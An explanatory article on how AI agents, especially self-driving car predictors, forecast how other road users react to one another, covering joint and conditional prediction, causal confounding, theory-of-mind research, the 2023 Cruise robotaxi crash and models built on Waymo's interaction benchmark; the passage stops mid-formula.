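# Do AI agents anticipate how third parties will react to one another?

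## What it means to predict how others react to one another

Third-party prediction means forecasting how other agents will act on and respond to one another, rather than how they will respond to oneself. An agent is anything that takes in its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian, a delivery robot, or a program that trades or negotiates. People often make these predictions. A cyclist waiting behind two cars at a junction tries to predict which driver will let the other through, and a party host who expects two cousins to argue seats them at opposite ends of the table. Artificial agents face the same problem when they share a road, a game or a computer with several others. What two others do to each other can quickly affect the agent too, as when a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.

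Several fields study this ability under different names. Engineers of self-driving cars treat it as a branch of trajectory prediction, which forecasts where road users will move over the next few seconds. Psychologists study something close to it in theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and use them to predict behaviour. Primatologists test whether monkeys know the relationships between other members of their troop. The fields' terms don't match well, so a small example will help define them.

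### Three tasks for one agent

Let A be the ego agent, meaning the agent whose predictions and choices we are studying, and let B and C be two other agents nearby. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "ego agent" only for the self-driving car, but the term can also describe a negotiator or a game player.

A's simplest task is to forecast separately where B will go and where C will go. The forecast for B may take account of the road, B's speed and everything C has done so far, but it leaves out what C will do next.

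A harder task is to forecast how others will react to the agent itself, such as whether car B will brake if the agent's own car, A, pulls out. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) describes a system that forecasts what the surrounding cars will do twice, once with A in the scene and once without it. The difference between the two forecasts is the other cars' predicted response to A.

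Third-party prediction means predicting how other agents will react to one another, such as what driver C will do if driver B brakes, and what B will do if C brakes. An agent can be good at predicting reactions to itself and still fail at this. Suppose driver A merges into a gap ahead of B while C follows close behind B. A may foresee that B will brake but expect nothing unusual from C, who is not looking at A. Then C swerves into the next lane to avoid B. A caused the swerve by making B brake, but did not foresee it because A had no model of how C would react to B.

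### Marginal, joint and conditional prediction

Write h for the history A has observed, a for the action A is considering, and b and c for what B and C do next. A marginal prediction is a forecast for each other agent separately: p(b | h, a) for B and p(c | h, a) for C. To get the chance of a combined future out of marginal predictions, A has to multiply them, which amounts to assuming that

p(b, c | h, a) = p(b | h, a) × p(c | h, a).

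This means that, given the history and A's own action, learning B's move would give A no further information about C's. Shi and colleagues write marginal prediction for n road users as the same kind of product, p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ). They contrast it with joint prediction, p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), a single forecast of all their futures together.

Conditional prediction forecasts one agent's future given a stated future of another, p(c | b, h, a). It is also a building block for joint prediction, because the rules of probability guarantee that

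p(b, c | h, a) = p(b | h, a) × p(c | b, h, a).

A can therefore first forecast what B will do, and then what C will do given that forecast. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes an existing system, M2I, that works this way on pairs of road users. It labels one the influencer and the other the reactor, makes a marginal forecast of the influencer's path, and then forecasts a path for the reactor that is consistent with the influencer's.

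An example shows what the product formula leaves out. Suppose roadworks have left a single lane open on a street. B and C arrive from opposite ends at the same moment, and A, a robot car, waits behind B. When drivers meet here, one always goes while the other waits, and each side goes first half the time.

| Outcome at the gap | Joint prediction | Product of marginal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| B goes, C waits | 50% | 25% |
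| B waits, C goes | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% |

Both marginal predictions are right, because B and C each go half the time. But if A multiplies them together, it predicts a one-in-four chance of a head-on crash and a one-in-four chance of a standoff. Neither ever happens, because one agent always yields when the other proceeds. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) uses this same pairing to illustrate what joint prediction adds.

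Mutual information measures the size of the loss:

I(B; C | h, a) = Σ p(b, c | h, a) × log₂( p(b, c | h, a) / ( p(b | h, a) × p(c | h, a) ) ),

where the sum runs over every combination of b and c. Combinations that never occur contribute nothing. Each of the two that do occur contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5, for a total of 1 bit. That is all the uncertainty there was about C: before A learns B's move, C's is a coin toss, and afterwards it is settled. Real drivers are less tidy. If both went in 5% of meetings and both waited in another 5%, the figure would drop to about 0.53 bits, and the marginal predictions would still put the chance of both going at 25%, five times too high.

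This kind of error is easy to miss because a score that grades each car's forecast separately would not penalize the right-hand column of the table. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that marginal forecasts can combine into futures that contradict the joint distribution, and that marginal metrics can hide the contradiction. There is also no easy fix. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes a method, which it calls naive, that multiplies the confidence scores of separately predicted paths and keeps the highest-scoring combinations. At the one-lane gap, all four combinations score 0.25, so the method cannot rank one above another.

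Engineers have nonetheless had a good reason to prefer marginal prediction, because it takes far less computation. If each of ten road users might follow any of six paths, marginal prediction needs 60 probabilities, while a full table of combined futures needs more than 60 million. Practical joint predictors must avoid filling in that whole table.

### Correlation and reaction

A joint prediction of two agents' behavior can be perfect even when neither reacts to the other. Suppose two cars side by side stop at the same red light. If A's history does not include the light, the two stops look closely linked, although neither driver paid attention to the other. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) used the mutual information between two vehicles' futures as an "interactivity score" to search a large set of real driving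 recordings for pairs that influence each other. The pairs their metrics picked out included two vehicles slowing in parallel lanes because a traffic light had changed. They noted that their model could not distinguish correlation from causation.

Adding the light to the history h would remove this false link, but this works only for common causes that A can observe. A siren or a radio message may reach B and C without reaching A. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it has the same value whether C responds to B or B responds to C.

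Two different arrangements at the one-lane gap would produce the same table and the same 1 bit. In the first, C watches B and takes whichever turn B leaves open. In the second, a road worker with a sign tosses a coin for each pair of cars and waves one through. In both, C goes whenever A sees B wait. To tell them apart, somebody has to make B wait, whatever B would otherwise have done, and then watch C. C will go every time if it is responding to B, but only half the time if it is obeying the sign. In causal notation, p(c | do(b)) is the distribution of C's behaviour when something outside the situation sets B's action, while p(c | b) is the distribution of C's behaviour on the occasions when B happens to act that way.

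If A is only observing and won't affect B or C, it may not need to know whether C is responding to B, since the correlation between their actions predicts C well enough. A does need to know how C responds to B when B departs from its usual behavior or when A's own move forces B to act, because the old correlation may then be useless for predicting C.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows how dangerous it can be for a car to treat its own path as something observed when it forecasts how others will react to it. In the paper's simulation, a human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way, but it accelerates hard instead. A model that treats the robot's path as an observation predicts that the human always yields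 and that the cars never collide. When the simulation forces the robot to follow that path, the human sometimes does not yield, and brakes much later when they do. A slower car normally speeds through only when the other driver is already holding back, so conditioning on the robot's path makes the model predict a cooperative driver, as if the driver had known the robot's plan in advance.

The same problem arises between B and C. If B goes through gaps in the recordings only after C has slowed, then "B goes" will predict "C slows" even where C would never slow for B. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an intervention that nobody made.

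Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the intervention part of training. Their agents learned by trial and error in simple computer games. At each step, an agent replaced its actual action with alternatives it could have taken, computed how the probabilities of another agent's actions would shift, and earned a reward for large shifts. Averaged over many steps, this reward corresponds to the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Mutual information can therefore measure reaction if the compared actions are set from outside, so that no common cause affects them.

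Their games also show that an agent can react to another without either obstructing the other. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, unable to see that part of the map, could take the movement as a sign that an apple was there, and it changed its plans accordingly. Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for its influence on others, which concerns reactions to oneself. Third-party prediction requires substituting a different action for B's while A watches C.

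### Breadth and nesting depth

Third-party prediction concerns the breadth of an agent's model, meaning how many links between agents it contains. If agent A is with ten others, there are ten links between A and the others, and 45 among the others themselves. Nesting depth is the number of layers of "A thinks that B thinks" in the model. It can grow without third parties, since two poker players can keep adding layers of reasoning about each other.

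The phrase "second-order" makes the two easy to confuse. In planning and everyday speech, a second-order effect is a knock-on effect, such as B's move changing C's. Psychologists use "second-order" to mean a belief about a belief. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates the psychologists' orders of belief. David thinks there is a newspaper on the table (zero order), that Jessica knows there is (first order), or that Jack believes Jessica knows (second order). The second-order example involves a link between two people other than David, which is probably why people mix up the meanings. But if David thinks "Jack believes that I know", that is also second-order, and it involves no third party. David can also predict that Jessica will leave if Jack takes the newspaper, which is third-party prediction without a nested belief.

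Monkeys can track how others relate to one another while showing no sign of reasoning about what others believe. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013) played recorded quarrels to 16 wild females from hidden loudspeakers. Each recording combined one female's aggressive calls with another's distress call, both from the listener's own group. Listeners looked towards the speaker for an average of 4.25 seconds when a low-ranking female seemed to be attacking a higher-ranking one, compared with 2.6 seconds when the quarrel fitted the hierarchy. The sample is small and the result only moderately strong (p = 0.039). Still, the listeners' surprise makes sense only if they knew how the two females ranked against each other, and it doesn't require them to have any idea what either female believed. *Acquisition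 and functional consequences of social knowledge in macaques* describes such knowledge as a "non-egocentric understanding" of the social world.

Some computer models also leave out beliefs about other agents' beliefs by design. One proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents the beliefs of a whole group as a single point moving through a geometric space. It covers the influence of many agents on one another but only first-order beliefs, because the computation needed for nested beliefs grows exponentially with each layer.

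Formal accounts of theory of mind can limit depth and breadth separately. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) sets the depth of reasoning that one agent attributes to another as the smaller of the agent's own capacity and its estimate of the other's. A separate function limits how many branches the agent keeps open at each layer, with fewer at deeper layers. The graph can link any two agents, but the procedures that infer beliefs pair the reasoning agent with each of the others in turn, and none pairs two of the others, B and C, with each other.

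Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, varied the number of characters in a story and the number of interactions between them. They trained a small language model from scratch on short stories about people moving objects between containers, with questions about first-order beliefs only, and then tested it on second- and third-order questions. With six characters, as the number of interactions rose from seven to eight to nine, second-order accuracy fell from 65.9% to 61.9% to 55.8%, and third-order accuracy fell from 63.6% to 57.4% to 45.7%. First-order accuracy stayed near 100%. More interactions made the nested questions harder, but the stories had already described those interactions, so the model did not have to predict how anyone would react.

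Depth is hard to test even by itself. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake move, and knew that the others saw it, that one event gives the answer and the nesting makes no difference. In Hi-ToM, an existing set of test stories, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had a different event behind each layer. On new questions built so that every layer affects the answer, four current models answered 73.5% correctly at first order and 20.0% at fourth. People answered about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, although they could not reread the stories. This fits an older finding from behavioural game theory, cited in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), that people reason one to three steps about others.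 The finding concerns level-k reasoning, in which each player picks the best response to opponents assumed to think one step less.

Third-party prediction does not require theory of mind. A program trained on enough examples of cars meeting at one-lane gaps can learn that one car yields when the other proceeds, without representing what either driver wants. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) objects that such pattern-based predictors cannot explain why people act as they do. Cuzzolin suggests that modelling minds could help most in rare situations, where past patterns offer little guidance, but concedes that how it would work with so little evidence is an open question. The case for modelling minds looks strongest when B and C know different things. If a parked van hides B from C, the usual pattern of one car yielding while the other proceeds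 no longer holds, and an agent that tracks who can see whom might notice this.

Social situations often demand both breadth and depth. *AI GameStore* (2026), which tests AI on games made for people, includes a scale for how much social reasoning a task requires. The top level involves reasoning about several minds at once, and the paper's example is leading a negotiation in which each party has its own beliefs about the others' intentions and bottom lines.

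### Four kinds of evidence

A system that works among several others may represent how two of them, B and C, will react to each other, and it may act on that representation. Researchers have four main ways to find out whether it does either.

Forecast accuracy is the easiest test to run. If a system's joint predictions fit the recorded futures better than the product of its marginal predictions for each agent, the system has picked up some dependence between the agents. But Tolstaya and colleagues found that most pairs of vehicles in driving data hardly interact, so a system can score well on average and still fail on the few pairs that do. Recorded data also favour the wrong model. Tang and colleagues point out that a predictor which treats A's plan as an observation will always beat one which treats it as an intervention, because the drivers in the recordings were themselves reacting to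 those around them. Before comparing scores, they propose checking that the later part of a planned path does not affect the forecast for earlier moments, as it should not, since nobody can react to what has not happened yet.

A second method is to remove or alter an agent. In a demonstration from *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), a learned model drove every car in a scene. The experimenters replaced one car's accelerations with five seconds of constant braking and reran the scene. The forecasts for the other cars hardly changed, because the model had learned that this car did not affect them. A null result like this is useful information about the model, but it doesn't show whether real drivers would have ignored the braking car, which is expensive and dangerous to test on a public road.

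Researchers can also give the forecaster B's true future and measure how much its forecast for C improves. Tolstaya and colleagues did this for more than eight million pairs of vehicles. The average error, weighted by the probability the model gave to each candidate path, fell by about 10%. The error of the best of its six most likely paths fell by only 3%, so the extra information mostly helped the model choose among paths it had already generated. Such an improvement shows that the model uses B's future to forecast C, but it can occur without C reacting to B, for example when both cars stop at the same red light.

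The remaining kind of evidence is choices that make sense only if the agent foresaw how one third party would react to another. Borgeaud and colleagues cite a finding that chimpanzees under attack exaggerate their screams when a bystander outranks the attacker. This makes sense if the victim expects the bystander to act against the attacker. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one bears directly on action. Its weakness is that a chimpanzee or a trained program may have learned that a certain move works in certain company, without forecasting anything when it chooses. A stricter test would be to change only the relation between B and C and see whether A's choice changes.

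## The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which ran her over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and much of what its software had forecast for each of them is on the public record. Cruise (2024) commissioned two reports and filed them with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash itself. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines and criticised their conclusions (Koopman,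 2024).

### The last eight seconds

The two cars had stopped side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove straight across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side. The pedestrian stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. In the video, she doesn't appear to look towards the Nissan and seems to be waving at the oncoming cars.

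| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | about 15 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking | 17.6 mph |
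| 1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer away | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, swerving left and then back to the right, before she fell. By then the robotaxi's software was recognising her only intermittently. It braked because something was in the road ahead, not because it was still tracking a person there. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided touching her if it had started braking just as she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact and 6.55 metres from the point where it hit her. It started braking about half a second later than that and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

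### Two forecasts and no comparison

Days after the crash, Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) divided a driverless car's job into seeing, predicting and deciding, and called prediction the hardest of the three. In this crash, the problem arose between predicting and deciding. Cruise's predictor was a neural network that used the movements of tracked objects and the surrounding scene to forecast the objects' likely paths. The planner, which chose the car's own path, compared these forecasts with the path it had planned. The Nissan seemed likely to stay in its lane and the pedestrian had already left the robotaxi's lane, so neither was in the way.

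The planner checked its forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian for conflicts with the robotaxi, but didn't compare them with each other. Exponent found that it "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the Nissan and the pedestrian. The conflict at 4.8 seconds can be found by comparing the two forecasts, but the planner never received a warning about it. At 4.6 seconds the robotaxi shifted to the right in its lane, which Koopman thinks may have been a response to the pedestrian as a possible obstacle in its own way.

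Besides comparing the two paths, the planner would have needed an estimate of how likely the Nissan was to give way, which is the kind of estimate joint prediction models address. Predicted paths for a car and a pedestrian often cross shortly before the driver stops, just as separate forecasts for two cars at a one-lane gap can suggest a crash that never happens. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's description of its software before releasing the report, so outsiders can't tell whether its predictor accounted for how the Nissan and the pedestrian would respond to each other.

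Still, the danger became clearer as the Nissan approached the pedestrian without slowing. A car travelling at 21.7 mph (9.7 metres per second) needs about 6.7 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and it covers that distance in 0.7 seconds at full speed. If the Nissan was holding roughly that speed, its driver could no longer have stopped in time from about 3.6 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. After that, only a swerve by the driver or a quick step by the pedestrian could have saved her. A planner that reacted only then would still have had 2.8 seconds before the robotaxi's last chance to stop.

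### Counting the pairs

A car that tracks n other road users forms n pairs with them, and they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs among themselves. With 20 others, 20 pairs include the car and 190 do not, so a planner that checks only for collisions involving its own car leaves out about 90% of all pairs. This share grows with the number of road users.

Twenty road users form 190 pairs. If the predictor gives six possible paths for each road user, each pair has 36 combinations of paths, which makes 6,840 comparisons in total. A car's computer can easily do that many, and most pairs are too far apart to need checking, so the amount of computing isn't a good reason to leave these comparisons out.

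False alarms are a more serious problem. If a typical pair set off one false alarm every 100 minutes, a car with 190 pairs would get almost two a minute, and passengers would not put up with a taxi that braked hard for each. The planner would have to ignore pairs whose collision couldn't affect the car, and match its response to the risk. A collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian clearly could have affected the robotaxi, since they were in the next lane and just ahead. The response could also have been gentle at first. The robotaxi was still speeding up when its forecasts for the two began to conflict, so holding its speed would have given it more time.

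### Was the crash foreseeable?

When the reports came out in January 2024, press coverage was favorable to Cruise's car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* said Exponent had found that the robotaxi "could not have predicted the accident", and Carrier Management (2024) used the same wording. Those words do not appear in Exponent's executive summary, which said the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. The summary also listed the car's "lack of anticipation of a potential future incursion" by her into its lane as a contributing factor. In an accompanying blog post, Cruise went further than its consultants and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

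Exponent's two statements are compatible if the robotaxi had time to anticipate the Nissan's collision with her, but not to react after it. Exponent's braking figures, though, suggest that reacting might have been enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had braked at least 0.78 seconds before reaching her. That left 2.1 seconds to detect the first collision and start braking. Koopman notes that the industry commonly advertises its cars' reaction times as superhuman.

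Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, for a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. A driver who reacted only when the Nissan hit her would have had 2.9 seconds. But by the same figures, a driver who became worried 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when the robotaxi's own forecasts came into conflict, would have had time to stop. Much of the dispute is about when to start counting the driver's reaction time, and starting earlier means expecting the driver to predict what two other people will do to each other.

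Cruise's staff thought it was too much to ask the car to anticipate the collision. On the morning after the crash, they met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The technology writer Luu transcribed the messages the staff exchanged afterwards. Alicia Fenrick, Cruise's deputy general counsel, called the officials "a little unrealistic" for expecting the car to predict that another vehicle would hit someone and to brake accordingly. A colleague complained that the DMV's staff "tend to ask insane hypotheticals", and Fenrick agreed. She prepared an answer for federal regulators that nobody could reasonably expect the other car to speed up and hit the pedestrian, and then expect the pedestrian to flip over it and end up in Cruise's lane.

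That answer combines predicting where the pedestrian would land with predicting that the Nissan might hit her. No planner could have worked out where she would land, and Exponent could not determine even afterwards how fast the Nissan had thrown her. Predicting that the Nissan might hit her was far easier, and would have been reason enough to slow down. Koopman argues that an accident in the next lane is dangerous because its outcome is so hard to predict. He also points out that if she had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back towards the sidewalk, across the robotaxi's path. To foresee that, the robotaxi would have needed to predict how she would respond to the Nissan.

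Koopman lists several warning signs that the robotaxi could have used: a pedestrian had stopped in a lane of moving traffic, the Nissan had hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, and the Nissan had then braked hard. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman blames limits in the robotaxi's programming for its failure to recognise that the Nissan was about to hit her. Part of the case against Cruise does not depend on predicting what the Nissan would do. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect them. Approaching more slowly would have given the robotaxi more time, whatever the Nissan did.

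Both sides rely on evidence that came mostly from Cruise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM. San Francisco's transport agency objected in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the two reports were not an accurate or complete account. Koopman recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light. This makes Exponent's finding about anticipation more believable, because the finding counted against the company that had hired Exponent. Exponent's view that the crash may have been unavoidable deserves more suspicion, especially because its own braking figures seem to suggest that it was avoidable.

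The public anger was mostly about what happened next. After a brief stop, the robotaxi's software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they met the DMV, which suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise also recalled its software. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, records that Cruise described the recall as relating to the car's behaviour after a collision, so it did not address the failure to anticipate one. In June 2024 the company agreed to pay California a $112,500 penalty (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). GM eventually shut Cruise down (Bauranov, 2026, *Crash Course for Robotaxis*).

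### What Waymo has published since

In December 2025, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described the design of its driving software, including fast and slow AI components that predict what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). Cruise's car also made such predictions, so it would be more revealing to know whether Waymo's planner checks its predictions against one another.

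In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a model of how people avoid crashes, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. Waymo uses the model, called ReD (Reference Driver), as a benchmark for its software, which should avoid crashes at least as well as a careful and competent human. If a benchmark like this were applied to the Cruise crash, the verdict on the robotaxi would depend on how much the model driver predicts what third parties will do. By Exponent's figures, a reference driver who notices the danger at 4.8 seconds stops in time, while one who notices it only when the Nissan hits the pedestrian does not.

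*Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes an earlier Waymo method that tests the software in conflicts started by other road users, where it has to take urgent evasive action. A test based on the Cruise crash would mainly measure perception and braking if it began when the pedestrian landed in front of the robotaxi. To test third-party prediction, it would have to begin while the Nissan was still approaching her and check whether the robotaxi slowed down before anyone entered its lane. A second run, in which the Nissan brakes normally, would show whether the software was responding to the danger the Nissan posed to her or just slowing for any pedestrian nearby.

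Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious errors by other drivers. Many such errors endanger the Waymo directly, so avoiding a crash doesn't require predicting how two other road users will affect each other.

Waymo's statistics on "secondary crashes", a term that usually means crashes following an earlier one, may come closer. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. Among crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, it counts 8 at intersections against 118 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 93%. It counts 9 secondary crashes against 13 expected, a difference it does not mark as statistically significant. With so few crashes, the true difference could be large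 or nonexistent. The category may also include cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo first, and a car can avoid a secondary crash by braking quickly, without having foreseen the first one.

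## Joint trajectory predictors on Waymo's interaction benchmark

Cruise's planner had a path for the Nissan and a path for the pedestrian, but never checked one against the other. A joint predictor forecasts both paths together, so a likely collision between them appears in the forecast. Much of the public research on such predictors relies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo released in 2021. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) introduced the dataset, which contains 574 hours of traffic from six US cities, cut into about 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The paper also set a task that requires forecasting two road users at once.

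### The interaction task

A model receives 1.1 seconds of a scene, sampled ten times a second. The data include the position, size and velocity of the tracked road users, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. The model must forecast where two labelled road users will go over the next 8 seconds. It submits six joint forecasts, each with one path per road user and a confidence score. It also receives data on the other road users in the scene but doesn't have to forecast their paths.

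Ordinary driving offers few good test cases, because vehicles mostly go straight at a steady speed. Ettinger and colleagues therefore searched a far larger collection of recordings using rules, such as one for two road users whose paths crossed within a given time. They found merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and other encounters between two road users. In the resulting validation set, 77.5% of the scenes involve two vehicles, 14.9% a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist.

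Scoring pairs also keeps the task manageable. *JFP* (Luo, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a limited version of the full problem of forecasting everyone in the scene together.

If neither labelled road user is the car that made the recording, the task is third-party prediction from that car's point of view. But the benchmark tests only forecasting, since the recording car makes no decision that depends on the forecast. It also doesn't score predictions of how a third road user responds to the first two.

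### How Waymo scores a joint forecast

Let b_t and c_t be the recorded positions of road users B and C at time step t, and let b_t^k and c_t^k be their positions in the model's k-th forecast. With T time steps, the joint error is

min over k of (1/2T) × Σ_t ( |b_t − b_t^k| + |c_t − c_t^k| ).

This measure is called joint minADE, for minimum average displacement error. It counts only the model's best forecast for both road users together. Suppose one forecast has B exactly right and C wrong by an average of 20 metres, while another has the reverse. Scoring B and C separately would give each an error of zero, but the joint error is 10 metres, the average of 0 and 20.

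For the miss rate, a forecast misses at 8 seconds if either road user's predicted position is more than 6 metres too far forward or back, or more than 3 metres to one side. The limits are tighter at 3 and 5 seconds, and they shrink by up to half for road users who are moving slowly at the start. A scene counts as a miss only if all six forecasts miss.

The overlap rate measures how often either road user touches anything, at any moment, in the model's most confident forecast. Ettinger and colleagues defined it to include contact between the two forecast road users. But Luo and colleagues found that Waymo's scoring software compared the forecasts only with the recorded movements of others, so a model could forecast B and C driving through each other without penalty. They and later researchers made their own measurements of overlap between forecasts.

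Six guesses are generous for a pair. At the one-lane gap, a model that forecasts each car separately has only four combinations to submit, so its guesses always include the true outcome. Its joint error and miss rate could be perfect even though it assigns a one-in-four probability to a head-on crash. Waymo ranks entries by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and also accounts for confidence, so a wrong forecast made with high confidence lowers the score. Overlaps between forecasts would reveal the mistake more directly, but they don't affect the ranking.

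### Influencers and reactors

If each road user has six candidate paths, eight road users have 6⁸ combined futures, or about 1.7 million, and 40 have about 10³¹. The main designs differ in how they avoid listing every combination.

M2I splits a pair of road users into an influencer and a reactor. It multiplies the probability of the influencer's path, p(b | h), by the probability of the reactor's path given the influencer's, p(c | b, h). The formula holds whichever road user comes first, but in practice it helps to start with the one whose path depends less on the other's. M2I learns the order from recordings, labelling as the influencer whoever first reached the place where the two paths come closest. It then forecasts six paths for the influencer and, for each of those, six for the reactor, and keeps the six most probable of the 36 pairs.

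With the same underlying network, M2I had an mAP of 0.09 at 8 seconds, compared with 0.07 for separate forecasts. On a different network, M2I cut the share of vehicle pairs whose most likely paths overlapped from 42% to 20%.

M2I's results also show why third parties' reactions to one another are harder to forecast than their reactions to oneself. The average error in a reacting vehicle's predicted final position was 3.45 metres with no information about the influencer, 2.43 metres with the influencer's true path, and 3.49 metres with M2I's own best prediction of that path. A self-driving car has its own plan and can use it to forecast how C will react, but to forecast how C will react to B, it must first predict what B will do. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* proposes a compromise in which the model needs only a rough idea of the influencer's path, such as the left turn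 suggested by an indicator light.

The order of arrival is also weak evidence of which driver influenced the other. One driver may reach the meeting point first because the other had already decided to wait.

### A graph of influences

M2I was built for two road users. To extend the idea to a whole scene, Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, arranged road users in a directed graph, where an arrow from one to another means that the first influences the second. Each path then depends only on the paths of that road user's direct influencers:

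p(s₁, …, sₙ | h) = Π_i p(s_i | paths of i's influencers, h).

A network first classifies every pair of road users as either not interacting or having one influence the other. The model forecasts the road users whom nobody influences, then uses their paths to forecast those they influence, and so on until everyone has a path. If a pedestrian makes one car brake and that car makes the next one brake, the model forecasts the pedestrian first, then the first car, then the second. It forecasts six versions of the scene this way in parallel, so it never has to list the combinations of individual paths.

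The procedure fails if the arrows form a loop, because there is then no road user to start from. Rowe and colleagues break each loop by deleting the arrow the network predicts with the least confidence. At an all-way stop, where every driver may be watching the next, the deleted arrow may represent a real influence.

FJMP's results come from two other datasets, INTERACTION and Argoverse 2, rather than Waymo's benchmark. Rowe and colleagues compared it with a version of the model that forecast everyone at once without the graph, which is a tougher comparison than separate forecasts. The gains were small. On INTERACTION, the graph reduced the average error in final position by 2%, from 0.643 to 0.630 metres. The error fell by 3.3%, from 0.854 to 0.826 metres, among road users who interacted and whose movements were hard to extrapolate, the group for which a larger gain was expected.

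A few links provided most of the benefit. In a test that used interactions identified from the recordings, a graph linking 4.5% of the pairs did almost as well as one linking 18% and ran nearly twice as fast. This is encouraging for a planner that has to handle 190 pairs, provided it can identify the few that matter.

### Scoring pairs of paths

Luo and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, avoided ordering the road users at all. Their model, JFP, begins with separate forecasts from an existing predictor, MultiPath++, and gives each combination of paths an "energy", which is low for plausible combinations:

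p(s₁, …, sₙ | h) = exp(−E) / Z, where E = −Σ_i log q(s_i | h) + Σ_(i,j) E_pair(s_i, s_j).

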